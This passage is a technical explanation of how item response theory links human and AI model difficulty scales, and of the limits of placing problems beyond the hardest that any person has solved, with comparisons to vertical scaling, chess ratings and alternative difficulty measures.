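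This also affects the hard problem that lies 4 logits above the average model. It is 6 logits above the average person if it requires formula ability, but 4 if it requires diagram ability. No person has solved it, so researchers can't tell from people's answers which ability it requires. They could tell from models' answers if some models are relatively better at formulas and others at diagrams. But in the simplest case that Bechger and colleagues describe, the two abilities are perfectly correlated within each group. Every model is then exactly 2 logits further ahead in formula ability than in diagram ability, so the models' answers fit both positions equally well. Researchers would have to decide from the problem's content which ability it requires.

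## What a difficulty above the human ceiling means

The human ceiling is the difficulty above which nobody in the calibration sample answers correctly. An item above it can still get a number on the linked scale, such as the 6 that mean/sigma linking gave the hard problem in the four-anchor example. But people's answers contribute very little to that number.

### What people's failures show

An item that everyone misses has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty, because raising the difficulty b always makes the failures more likely. The failures can only rule out difficulties that are too low.

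Suppose 1,000 people attempt an item and none solves it. If a randomly chosen person had more than a 0.3% chance of solving it, at least one success would have been more than 95% likely. The difficulty that corresponds to a 0.3% chance depends on the item's discrimination, which the failures don't determine either. The table assumes no guessing and normally distributed ability with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

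| Discrimination | Lower bound on difficulty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited (a vertical step) | 2.75 |

If the discrimination is unknown, the sample shows only that the difficulty is above about 2.75. Testing more people raises this bound slowly. With a discrimination of 1, a sample ten times as large raises it by 2.3.

Some methods still assign a finite difficulty to an item that nobody solved. Briggs's *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, a tutorial on scales that span several school grades, includes a method that limits the proportion correct to between 0.005 and 0.995 to avoid infinite values. An item that nobody solved would then be placed 2.58 standard deviations above the group's average, however hard it was.

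### From people to an item that only models solve

The number 6 came through a chain that runs from people to the anchors, from the anchors to models, and from models to the hard problem. With mean/sigma linking, we can write the result as

difficulty in human units = anchors' human mean + A × (item's model difficulty − anchors' model mean)

= 0.5 + 2 × (1 + 1.75) = 6

The anchors' position accounts for only 0.5 of the 6. The other 5.5 is the distance between the anchors and the hard problem, estimated from models' answers, multiplied by a conversion rate taken from the anchors. The calculation also assumes invariance, because the same conversion has to hold for an item harder than any anchor. Uto and colleagues tested a similar chain, but only on questions well within human ability.

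People's failures can still show that the estimated difficulty is too low, but no number of failures can show that it is too high. If the difficulty were 6 and the discrimination 1, about four in 1,000 people would solve the problem, so the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be only 2%.

### Three ways to read the number

A difficulty of 6 can be read as a prediction that a person with an ability of 6 would have an even chance of solving the problem. If ability is normally distributed and the scale represents the whole world, about eight living people are that able, and nobody has an ability of 10. The predictions that matter are therefore about people whose ability is far below the item's difficulty, such as the prediction that someone at θ = 3 has a 4.7% chance of solving this problem.

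Those predictions are correct only if the hard problem has the same difficulty and discrimination for people as for models, and the logistic curve describes people's chances even when they are tiny. The second condition is doubtful for research problems. About two-thirds of the four successes per 1,000 people would come from people with abilities between 0 and 2, who each have less than a 2% chance. If a problem takes years of specialist training, most of these people have no chance. Bezirhan and von Davier trace the choice of an S-shaped curve to data from 1925 on the percentage of children who succeeded at each age. Such data support the curve where some children succeed and others fail, but provide little evidence about its far tail.

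The number can also be read as the item's difficulty for models relative to other items, expressed in human units. Here, 6 means that the hard problem is 2.75 model units above the average anchor, and that one model unit equals two human units on the anchors. This reading doesn't predict what any person would do. It requires only that one dimension describes the models' results and that A and B describe the anchors well. Different anchors could give a different number, so anyone who reports one should name the anchors. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a population of models is a very volatile reference point, and expressing difficulty in human units helps with this problem.

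On the most ambitious reading, difficulty is a property of the item itself, whoever takes the test. This reading has some basis in Georg Rasch's work. According to *Equitable Test Equating*, a short history of the method, Rasch found a way to estimate item difficulties independently of the respondents' abilities. This requires that only ability and difficulty affect the chance of a correct answer. That is why θ cancelled in the 60-to-20 comparison of two items.

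The condition can hold well within one population. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Calibration Investigation with Focused Samples* (2021) compared calibrations of school test items on different samples of students, and most difficulties were comparable whichever grades supplied the answers. But a difficulty that doesn't depend on the abilities of a group's members can still depend on which group is chosen. Students found one of two chemistry items harder, while chatbots found the other harder, so those items have no difficulty that applies to both groups. For an item to have a difficulty independent of any test-taker, its difficulty relative to other items would have to be the same for every possible test-taker, including models that don't exist yet. The alternative is to define difficulty without test-takers, as Hernández-Orallo (2026) does in *Artificiality's First Exam*, using the complexity of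 the pattern behind an item.

The evidence so far supports interpreting a difficulty above the human ceiling only as how hard the item is for models relative to other items. Using that difficulty to predict how people would perform requires invariance between people and models, which fails for many items that both groups can solve.

### How the error grows away from the anchors

Even if invariance holds, A and B are estimates, and their errors affect every item that the analyst converts. If an item has a difficulty of b on the model scale, the linking error in its converted difficulty has a variance of

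Var(A)·b² + Var(B) + 2b·Cov(A, B)

This follows from the variance of a sum, with b treated as known. The uncertainty in the item's own difficulty adds A²·Var(b).

Suppose the four anchors' model difficulties each have an independent standard error of 0.1, which would take hundreds of models, and their human difficulties are exact. For mean/sigma linking, a first-order approximation gives Var(A) = 0.032, Var(B) = 0.108 and Cov(A, B) = 0.056. The formula then gives these standard errors:

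| Difficulty on the model scale | In human units | Standard error from linking |
|---|---|---|
| −1.75 (anchors' average) | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| −1 (hardest anchor) | 2 | 0.17 |
| 1 (hard problem) | 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 14 | 1.21 |

The error is smallest at the anchors' average and eventually grows in proportion to the distance from it, because any error in the conversion rate A is multiplied by that distance. For the hard problem, the error is five times as large as at the anchors' average.

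Leaving out the covariance would understate the hard problem's standard error as 0.37 instead of 0.50. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* avoids the approximation by drawing many plausible sets of item parameters, finding A and B for each draw, and applying them to every item in that draw. The spread of the results then includes the linking error and its dependence on the item parameters.

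Hard items also share the linking error, so their converted difficulties tend to be wrong in the same direction. Any positive A preserves their order. Two problems at 1 and 3 on the model scale are 4 apart in human units, with a standard error from linking of only 0.36.

### Moving one anchor

One anchor item that works differently for models than for humans can distort the link far more than sampling error. Suppose the hardest anchor has a difficulty of −2 on the model scale instead of −1, and nothing else changes. The anchors' model difficulties are now −2.5, −2, −1.5 and −2, so their mean falls to −2 and their standard deviation to 0.354. Then A = 1.118 / 0.354 = 3.16, and B = 0.5 + 3.16 × 2 = 6.82.

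| | Hardest anchor at −1 | Hardest anchor at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.16 |
| B | 4 | 6.82 |
| Hard problem's difficulty in human units | 6 | 10 |
| Hard problem's discrimination in human units | 1 | 0.63 |
| Chance of success at θ = 3 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Average person's chance of success | 0.25% | 0.18% |

The hard problem's difficulty moves from 6 to 10, although no person or model answered it differently. An item at the original centre of the anchors, with a model difficulty of −1.75, would move only from 0.5 to 1.3.

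The predicted chances change less than the difficulty because the discrimination falls too. If we kept the discrimination at 1, a difficulty of 10 would give a person at θ = 3 a 0.09% chance of success, about a thirteenth of the correct figure, so a difficulty above the human ceiling means little without its discrimination.

An analyst would notice the problem in this case, because the hardest anchor converts to 0.5 in human units although its human difficulty is 2, while the other three anchors still give A = 2 and B = 4. If the two hardest anchors had both shifted, two anchors would fit one link and two would fit another. The analyst could not tell from the data which pair to trust, because DIF can be identified only relative to other items.

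### Hiding the strongest people

DIF tests can't show whether the hard problem itself is invariant, because people's success rate on it is zero at every ability level in the sample. An item with a difficulty of 7 for people could easily produce the same record of failures as one with a difficulty of 12. There may also be nobody as able as the models that solve it, so there would be no one to compare them with.

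Researchers can get closest to a test by creating an artificial ceiling within the human range:

1. Rank 2,000 people on a separate set of items and set aside the answers of the top 100.
2. Find the items that none of the other 1,900 solved, or almost none.
3. Calibrate the anchors on the 1,900, link them to the model scale, and estimate the difficulty of the items from step 2 using only models' answers.
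4. Estimate the ability of the top 100 from the anchors, predict how many of them will solve each hidden item, and compare the predictions with their actual answers.

The ranking has to use items other than the hidden ones. Otherwise, some people would be in the top 100 because they happened to solve the hidden items, which would make those items look too easy.

Choosing items because people failed them favours items that are harder for people than models' answers suggest, so the predictions will tend to be too optimistic about the top 100. This is useful in this test because the same selection applies to real unsolved problems. Mathematicians call a problem open because people have tried it and failed, so open problems are not a random sample of the problems that are equally difficult for models.

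In practice, the most able people are rarely the only ones who solve an item. If ability is normally distributed, an item with a difficulty of 4 and a discrimination of 1 would get about 13 correct answers from the top 100 people and 43 from the other 1,900. An item with a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 3 would get about nine from the top 100 and two from everyone else. Only items with high discrimination, like the second one, come close to meeting the condition in step 2. For items with lower discrimination, researchers could also withhold the other 1,900 people's answers, so that the calibration includes no correct human answers to those items.

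If the top 100 solve fewer of the hidden items than predicted at every difficulty level, the link places hard items too low. If the shortfall grows with an item's predicted difficulty, A is probably too small. Repeating the test with the top 20%, 5% and 1% hidden would show how quickly the predictions get worse as the ceiling moves down. Success would support the chain for steps of about that size in the same subject. It wouldn't prove that a step several times longer is safe, but failure would be a strong reason not to attempt one.

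### Scales across school grades

Test developers have faced a milder version of this problem since at least the 1920s. A reading test that suits twelfth-graders is far too hard for first-graders, so no group can usefully take both a first-grade and a twelfth-grade test. Testing agencies solve this with vertical scaling, in which each grade's test shares some items with the next grade's. Analysts use the shared items to estimate the shift in scale between neighbouring grades, then add up the shifts to place all the grades on one scale.

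The method works well when its assumptions hold. Briggs simulated grades 3 to 6 with 1,000 students per grade and 20 items on each test, 10 of them shared between neighbouring grades. The three estimated shifts were 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40 logits. Their unrounded values add up to 1.78, and the true difference was 1.8.

Engelhard and Osberg, in *Constructing a Test Network with a Rasch Measurement Model*, linked reading tests from prekindergarten to high school using answers from 3,982 students in Ohio. Their network connected some tests by more than one route, so they could check the links against one another. One pair of tests was 1.10 logits apart when linked directly and 0.97 when linked through a third test. They judged the overall fit relatively good, but their estimates of test difficulty differed by 0.6 logits on average from earlier estimates that had used less of the linking information.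 Researchers could run the same check on the hard problem by linking it to people through two separate groups of models.

Real vertical scales depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Briggs, Weeks and Wiley (2008), in *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning*, built eight scales from the same answers to Colorado's reading tests, varying the item response model, the calibration and the scoring method. All eight methods were defensible, and each grade had about 55,700 students a year. The average for grade 3 was close to zero on every scale, but the average for grade 7 ranged from 0.77 to 1.16. Differences in the unit explain part of this range, but dividing the growth by each scale's standard deviation in grade 3 still leaves a range of 0.78 to 1.36. These differences arose over four school years, with people at every step, and the gap between the anchors and the hard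 problem is several times larger.

The choice of anchor items also affects the scale. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, linked mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7 using shared items from the upper grade, the lower grade or both. Estimated growth was much larger with upper-grade items than with lower-grade items, and the mixed set fell in between. The upper-grade items also seemed more vulnerable to problems that make scores hard to compare across grades. This complicates linking people and models, because the hardest anchors that people can solve are the closest to the problems of interest but may also be the least reliable.

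Such disagreements arise partly because the tests measure different things at different grades. *Distorting Value Added* (Martineau, 2006) notes that a scale covering many grades also covers a wide range of content, so scores from different parts of it are not interchangeable. The paper also shows mathematically that this shift in content can make effective teachers look ineffective when their students are outside the range that the grade's test measures well. The content would change far more on a scale from school algebra to research mathematics than on one from grade 3 to grade 8.

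Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, raise a more basic doubt about distances on these scales. Across 16 US states, growth in mathematics from grade 5 to grade 6 ranged from 0.06 to 0.84 standard deviations. In two states, linking produced a lower average for one grade than for the grade below it. The states and their contractors adjusted the scores so that the averages rose smoothly. Dadey and Briggs argue that if such adjustments are acceptable, the scales may convey only order, and comparing amounts of growth between them could be meaningless. The same doubt applies above the human ceiling. Models' answers can show that one problem is harder than another, but the claim that it is 4 units harder depends on the logistic curve and the link.

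In vertical scaling, an eighth-grade item may be too hard for every third-grader, but eighth-graders can solve it, so their answers can confirm or correct its position on the scale. No human answers can do this for an item above the human ceiling. Researchers could use existing data from several grades to run a version of the hidden-experts test. They could hide the answers of grades 6 to 8, predict the difficulty of those grades' items from the answers of younger students and models, and compare the predictions with the difficulties estimated from the hidden answers.

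### Chess engines on a human scale

Chess ratings have extended a human scale beyond the best human for years. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The Elo formula for expected score is the Rasch model's curve with the opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. One logit equals about 174 Elo points. As Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player who wins or loses every game needs special treatment in the formula, just as a perfect or zero score does in IRT.

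Games between computers give only relative ratings, so the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) had to use games against people to set the level of its rating list. According to an SSDF FAQ, it used several hundred such games from serious tournaments, and US ratings were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones for players of the same strength. The level therefore also depended on which people served as anchors.

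The SSDF had to correct the link repeatedly. Chess Programming Wiki records that it lowered its list several times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top ratings were too high compared with people's. Lowering every rating by the same amount corrects an error in B. If only the top ratings were too high, the error was in A, and lowering the whole list would have made the weaker programs' ratings too low. Without enough games between people and programs of different strengths, nobody could tell whether the error was in A or B.

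Later programs were rated far above the human range. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) put the program Lc0 0.29.0 at 3610 after 297 games, the first rating above 3600 on that list. The highest human rating that Regan gives is Magnus Carlsen's 2882 from 2014. If both numbers were on the same scale, a player rated 2882 would score about 1.5% against the program, the equivalent of three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. An error of 150 points in linking the two scales would change that score to 0.6% or 3.5%.

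That prediction has hardly any direct support. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* says that engine ratings come purely from games between computers. A rating of 3610 therefore mainly shows where an engine stands among programs, in units that originally came from people. Such ratings work well for comparing programs, but their level relative to people is partly a matter of choice. In a forum post about a "humanized" engine list, for instance, the compiler set one version of Lc0 to 3100 because that value made the other ratings fairly consistent with people's results against engines. The compiler also rated standard engines nearly 160 points lower in rapid than in faster blitz games, because people do better against engines when they have more time. A person's chance of solving a hard problem should also depend on time, so a human difficulty needs a stated time limit.

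### When models solve everything or nothing

If every model also misses an item, the models' answers, like people's, give only a lower bound on its difficulty. Suppose 100 models with normally distributed abilities all miss a problem that has a discrimination of 2 on the model scale. Its difficulty is probably above 2.6 in model units, or 9.1 in human units with A = 2 and B = 4. A problem at 12 on the human scale would be almost impossible to tell apart from one at 30. If many of the models are related, the bound is lower.

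If every model solves an item, their answers give only an upper bound on its difficulty. When all 100 models solve an item with the same discrimination, its difficulty is probably below −2.6 on the model scale, or −1.1 in human units. If 1,000 people had all missed that item, its human difficulty would have to be at least 6.3. These bounds contradict each other, so either the item works differently for people and models or the link is wrong. This is one of the few cases where an item that no person solves can provide evidence against invariance.

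With stronger models, the contradiction can disappear, but then the item's difficulty can't be estimated precisely. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 2 in both groups, and the models are the strong ones whose ability in human units was θ + 10. If 100 of these models all solve the item, its difficulty is probably below 7.4, and if 1,000 people all miss it, its difficulty is probably above 3.9. Within most of that range, all values fit the answers about equally well.

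Weaker models can narrow the range if some of them solve the item and others miss it. Older models therefore remain useful for calibration long after newer ones have replaced them elsewhere. But they can't help with an item that no model has solved. As Hernández-Orallo points out, IRT cannot predict the difficulty of such an item, so an estimate has to be based on something other than right and wrong answers, such as solution time or the item's complexity.

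## Other ways to place problems above the human range

Researchers have proposed at least four measures of difficulty that do not link people's right and wrong answers to models' answers. They are based on how rare success is, how long people take, how much information a solver has to find, and which of two problems a language model judges to be harder. Each replaces the assumption of measurement invariance with a different one.

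### The share of people who would succeed

Romero and colleagues define an item's difficulty by the share p of the world's population that would solve it:

L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, an item that one person in 100 would solve has a difficulty of 2, and an item that one in 1,000 would solve has a difficulty of 3. The hard problem in the four-anchor example, which about four people in 1,000 would solve, has a difficulty of 2.4.

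Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of the world's population, so the researchers used language models to estimate p. They started from text-only items with known success rates, taken from PISA, TIMSS, ICAR (a public set of reasoning questions), a reasoning test in the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench (401 questions that 189 British and American adults had answered).

For each item, a language model received the question, its answer, a description of the people who took the test, and their success rate. It then estimated how often a randomly chosen person in the world would succeed. In one PISA question, for example, test-takers had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% of the 15-year-olds solved it. The model's estimate for the world has to account for adults who have forgotten the algebra and people who never learned it.

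The researchers couldn't check the estimates for the world, so they tested the method on a smaller extrapolation. The language models used the success rate of one subgroup, such as the women or the students of one country, to predict the success rate of everyone who took the test. The table gives the average error in percentage points, along with the error from assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup.

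| Test | Five language models | Subgroup's rate, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 | 6.8 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 | not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 | 12.9 |

The language models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, only two of the five had a smaller error than the unadjusted rates, and all five ordered the items less well. Their predictions correlated at most 0.71 with the actual rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates. The correlation also depended on the country. It was about 0.59 in a mostly Western and English-speaking group but 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland and Egypt.

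Going from a test's sample to the whole world is a much larger extrapolation, and the language models disagreed about it. On TIMSS, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the students' actual success rates by an average of 9 percentage points, and the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore differ from each of the other models' by at least 34 points on average.

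Errors in percentage points are also a poor measure of accuracy on hard items. An error of three points hardly matters for an item that half the world can solve, since it changes L from 0.30 to 0.28. But if the true share is 1% and the estimate is 4%, L falls from 2 to 1.4. For an item that nobody in the sample solved, the language model has to turn a rate of zero into a tiny share, with no data on how small it should be.

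### Why one base does not fit every ability

Romero and colleagues used their estimates to recalibrate ADeLe, a set of 18 rating scales that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. A language model rates how much an item demands of each ability or kind of knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, each level was meant to be ten times rarer in the population than the one below it.

To test this, the researchers grouped the items by their highest-rated demand, averaged the estimated difficulties at each level, and fitted a straight line through the averages. On a base-10 scale, a slope of m means each level makes success 10^m times rarer, so the fitted base is 10^m. The table shows five of the results.

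| Main demand | Fitted base | How much rarer success is two levels up |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (time needed) | 32 | 1,000 times |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 times |

A written description defines each level, and the descriptions for different abilities may not be equally far apart. Solving a level 4 problem in volume may therefore be more or less rare than solving one in spatial reasoning.

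The fitted bases are rough estimates. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the highest levels contain few items. One line, for reasoning about other people's minds, sloped the wrong way. Random errors in the ratings would also flatten the slopes, so a low base may partly reflect poor ratings.

Researchers could still rate the demands of a problem that has no human success rate and extend the fitted line to it, but the choice of base matters most in this case. An increase of five levels makes success 16 times rarer with the base for quantitative reasoning and 100,000 times rarer with a base of 10.

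### The time a person would need

Completion time is another natural unit for hard problems, since a task can take a person an hour, a week or several years. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fitted a 2PL to models' successes and failures on tasks in software engineering, machine learning, hacking and office work. For 170 of the tasks, they also had human completion times from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. They used these tasks to fit a straight line:

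log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variance in log time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder takes about five times as long. The slope and intercept correspond to A and B, and the timed tasks serve as anchors.

The researchers then predicted times for tasks they hadn't used to fit the line. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they compared the predictions with the time the first human team or player took to solve each challenge in competition. The predictions had an R² of 0.45, and 92.3% were between half and twice the actual time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated the times from the task descriptions, got the order roughly right but consistently overestimated.

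The 92.3% is less impressive than it sounds because, combined with an R² of 0.45, it suggests that most of the challenges had fairly similar human times. If the errors in log time are normally distributed, guessing the same typical time for every challenge would put about 81% of them within a factor of two.

The link to the timed tasks is also weak. Of the 14 models with results on METR's tasks, six also had results on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, and only one, GPT-4o, had results on Cybench. The position of the hacking challenges relative to the timed tasks therefore depends on a few models, all from early 2025 or before.

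BRIDGE assumes that difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming invariance. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) examines one reason this assumption might fail. It compares how long strong human solvers take on a set of mathematical programming puzzles with how much computation models need. An AI system may be much faster than people on small problems but slower on large ones if the time it needs grows quickly enough with problem size.

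One explanation it considers is that a long chain of reasoning has a roughly constant risk per unit of time of going irrecoverably wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour. On the BRIDGE scale, with a discrimination of 1, its chance on an eight-hour task is about 7%. If every hour of human time instead carried the same risk of a fatal error, the chance would be 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. The two curves agree at one hour but imply very different difficulties for long tasks.

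### The information needed to find the answer

Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty without using anyone's test results. Each item is a sequence, and the solver must give the next five terms exactly. One sequence begins "yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5". Its rule is to reverse the name of each month, keep the first three letters and add a running number.

An item's difficulty is the cost of the cheapest hint that lets a small language model, the reference model, continue the sequence:

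difficulty = the minimum over all hints of [cost of the hint + log₂(tokens generated)]

A hint is measured in bits, as −log₂ of the probability that the reference model assigns to the hint's text after reading the visible terms. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. The second part of the sum covers computation, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The sum comes from Leonid Levin's work on searching systematically through all possible programs, where each extra bit doubles the length of the search.

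One item cycles through Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. Its first 13 terms include only four of the five tastes. Without a hint, the reference model Qwen3-14B repeated those four and left out umami. The 30.8-bit hint "basic tastes" failed in the same way. The 31.6-bit hint "5 basic tastes" worked after 1,184 tokens, so the item's difficulty is 31.6 + log₂(1,184), or 41.8 bits.

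To build the test, a larger language model invented 151 rules and their sequences. In a check, 107 of the rules each reliably produced the same sequence. For 71 of these, no rule of similar complexity fitted the visible terms but continued differently. The test consists of the 51 sequences from this group that Qwen3-14B could continue, with or without a hint. Twelve other models then each attempted every item three times.

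The Spearman correlation between item difficulty and the models' success was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67). The six strongest models succeeded in 98% of attempts at items below 50 bits and 19% of attempts at items above 190 bits.

Because the rule comes first, the test-maker can rate an item's difficulty before anyone has solved it. Hernández-Orallo estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, succeeds less than a third of the time between 190 and 380 bits. Only ten items lie in that range. Five of them went unsolved by all twelve models, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten in most of its attempts, and the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 3% to 56%. There is good evidence that very hard items exist, but the difficulty at which they begin is uncertain.

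This method assumes that the information a small language model needs in a hint is also what makes an item hard for other solvers. The assumption fails for two of the ten items the method ranks hardest. Their smallest known hints spell out lists, such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, which is why they rank so high. The six strongest models could supply the lists themselves and solved the two items in 61% and 78% of their attempts.

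The results also depend on the reference model. The correlation was −0.72 on 38 items with Phi-4-reasoning and −0.53 on 32 items with the smaller Qwen3-8B. One item came to 11 bits under Qwen3-14B and 84 under Phi-4-reasoning. A much simpler measure, the number of characters in the full statement of the rule that takes the fewest bits, reached a correlation of −0.70 on the 51 items, so most of the predictive power doesn't depend on the details of the formula.

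The method also can't rate the difficulty of an open problem, because the test-maker has to know the answer to check whether a hint works. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that even where proofs are easy to verify, a theorem's difficulty is unknown until someone proves it.

### Asking models which problem is harder

Comparing problems in pairs requires neither an answer nor a test-taker. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, showed a language model two problems at a time and asked which was more difficult, with an instruction not to solve them. They then gave each problem a score β by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking from paired comparisons:

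P(i is judged harder than j) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(βᵢ − βⱼ)])

This is the Rasch curve with a second problem in place of the test-taker, so when two problems' scores differ by one unit, there is a 73% chance that the language model labels the higher-scoring one as harder.

The researchers used OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Comparing every pair of the 1,876 algebra problems would have taken about 1.76 million judgments, but 36 comparisons per problem were enough for fairly stable scores. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the scores and other measures of difficulty.

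| Problems | Compared with | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,876 competition algebra problems | Difficulty ratings | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 787 Cambridge reading questions | Difficulty from people's answers | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 34 questions from an Indian entrance exam | Candidates' results | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| The same algebra problems | The judge's own wrong answers | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The scores match ratings much better than they match results. The match with ratings is also partly a comparison between language models, because GPT-4o assigned the ratings for competitions that experts hadn't rated. The entrance exam has too few questions to support a conclusion, since the 95% interval for 0.24 runs from −0.11 to 0.53.

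The correlation in the last row is low partly because o3 solved 83.5% of the algebra problems, and a right-or-wrong result can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score. Correcting for this raises the correlation only from 0.24 to about 0.36. The problems a model rates hardest are often not the ones it gets wrong.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a similar pattern inside language models. Predictions from linear models trained on the language models' internal activations correlated with human difficulty ratings of competition problems at up to 0.88. For grade-school problems, whose difficulty ratings came from other language models' answers, the best correlation was 0.58. This fits the idea that language models have learned what people consider difficult, but it is only suggestive because the two sets of problems also differ in other ways.

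Ballon and colleagues also tested what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Reversing 10% of the judgments lowered the Pearson correlation with the original scores by less than 6%. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but a consistent bias, such as treating advanced vocabulary as a sign of difficulty, would not. The close agreement between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't rule out such a bias, because Li and colleagues found that larger models tend to converge on similar judgments of difficulty that differ from students' results.

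Ballon and colleagues propose the method for problems that neither people nor models can solve, but they tested it on problems that current models mostly solve. In place of invariance, the method assumes that a model can recognise how hard a problem is without being able to solve it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. A language model may rate the theorem as hard because its training data describe that history, which would not help it rate a newly invented problem.

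The distances between scores are even harder to interpret than the order. They measure how consistently the judge calls one problem harder, not how much harder it is to solve. A judge might always call a research problem harder than a school exercise, and always call a slightly longer exercise harder than a shorter one. Both gaps would then be large, and their size would depend mainly on how many comparisons the researchers ran.

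### Comparing the methods above the human ceiling

The table compares the four methods with linked difficulty on whether the number still refers to people and what evidence could count against it.

| Basis of the number | Does it refer to people above the ceiling? | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Only if invariance holds | The strongest people do better or worse than predicted |
| Share of the population | Yes, as long as someone can succeed | A large new sample has a different success rate |
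| Completion time | Yes, if more time leads to success | People finish much sooner or later than predicted |
| Bits | No | Success stops falling as the cost rises |
| Pairwise judgments | Not specified | Problems judged easier are solved no sooner |

Romero and colleagues' scale refers to people most directly and can extend past the ceiling of a small sample, but it has an upper limit. With about 8 billion people alive, a problem that only one of them can solve has a difficulty of 9.9 in base 10. If nobody can solve it, p is zero and the difficulty is infinite, so the scale can't distinguish problems slightly beyond the ability of everyone alive from those vastly beyond it.

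Completion time has no such limit. On the BRIDGE line, a problem ten units harder than an eight-hour task would take a person about 28,000 hours, or 14 working years. This prediction is meaningful if the work consists of many steps that a person could complete one after another, but a problem that requires an idea the person will never have has no completion time. BRIDGE also needs at least one model to solve a task for its difficulty estimate to be reliable, so Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench challenges that every model missed.

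The bit scale could be linked to human ability if people took the test, but Hernández-Orallo tested only models. The sequences lower on the scale look suitable as anchors, since many depend on familiar lists and simple operations. In the pairwise method, judges choose the "more difficult" problem, but the prompt doesn't specify for whom. The correlations suggest that the judges usually assess difficulty for people, but nothing ensures that they do so for problems that no person can solve.

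The methods also differ in how easily observations could contradict them. Claims about rare success can be tested, but only with many attempts, because ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures in a row. Predicted solving times and linked difficulties share a weakness, which is that a failure gives little evidence against them. If someone solved a supposed 14-year problem in a week, that would be strong evidence against the predicted time, but if they failed after a year, that would be almost none.

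A single surprising item is weak evidence against the bit scale. Every reported difficulty is an upper bound, so if models easily solve an item rated as hard, the search may have missed a hint that would give it a lower rating. If they fail an item rated as easy, its rule may be easy to state but almost impossible to infer, like a sequence made from the output of an encryption function. Hernández-Orallo discusses both cases and suggests that stronger models may eventually solve some items of the second kind. The scale would fail if difficulty stopped predicting success across many items. The evidence that it predicts success is already weaker near the top of the scale, where the correlation between difficulty and the six strongest models' success was −0.48 among items above 101 bits.

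The hidden-experts test would allow a fair comparison of several of these methods if researchers withheld completion times as well as answers. For problems that nobody has solved, they could record pairwise scores now and check later whether the problems with lower scores are solved first. They would have to account for how much effort each problem receives, since a famous problem may be solved before an easier one that nobody has tried.
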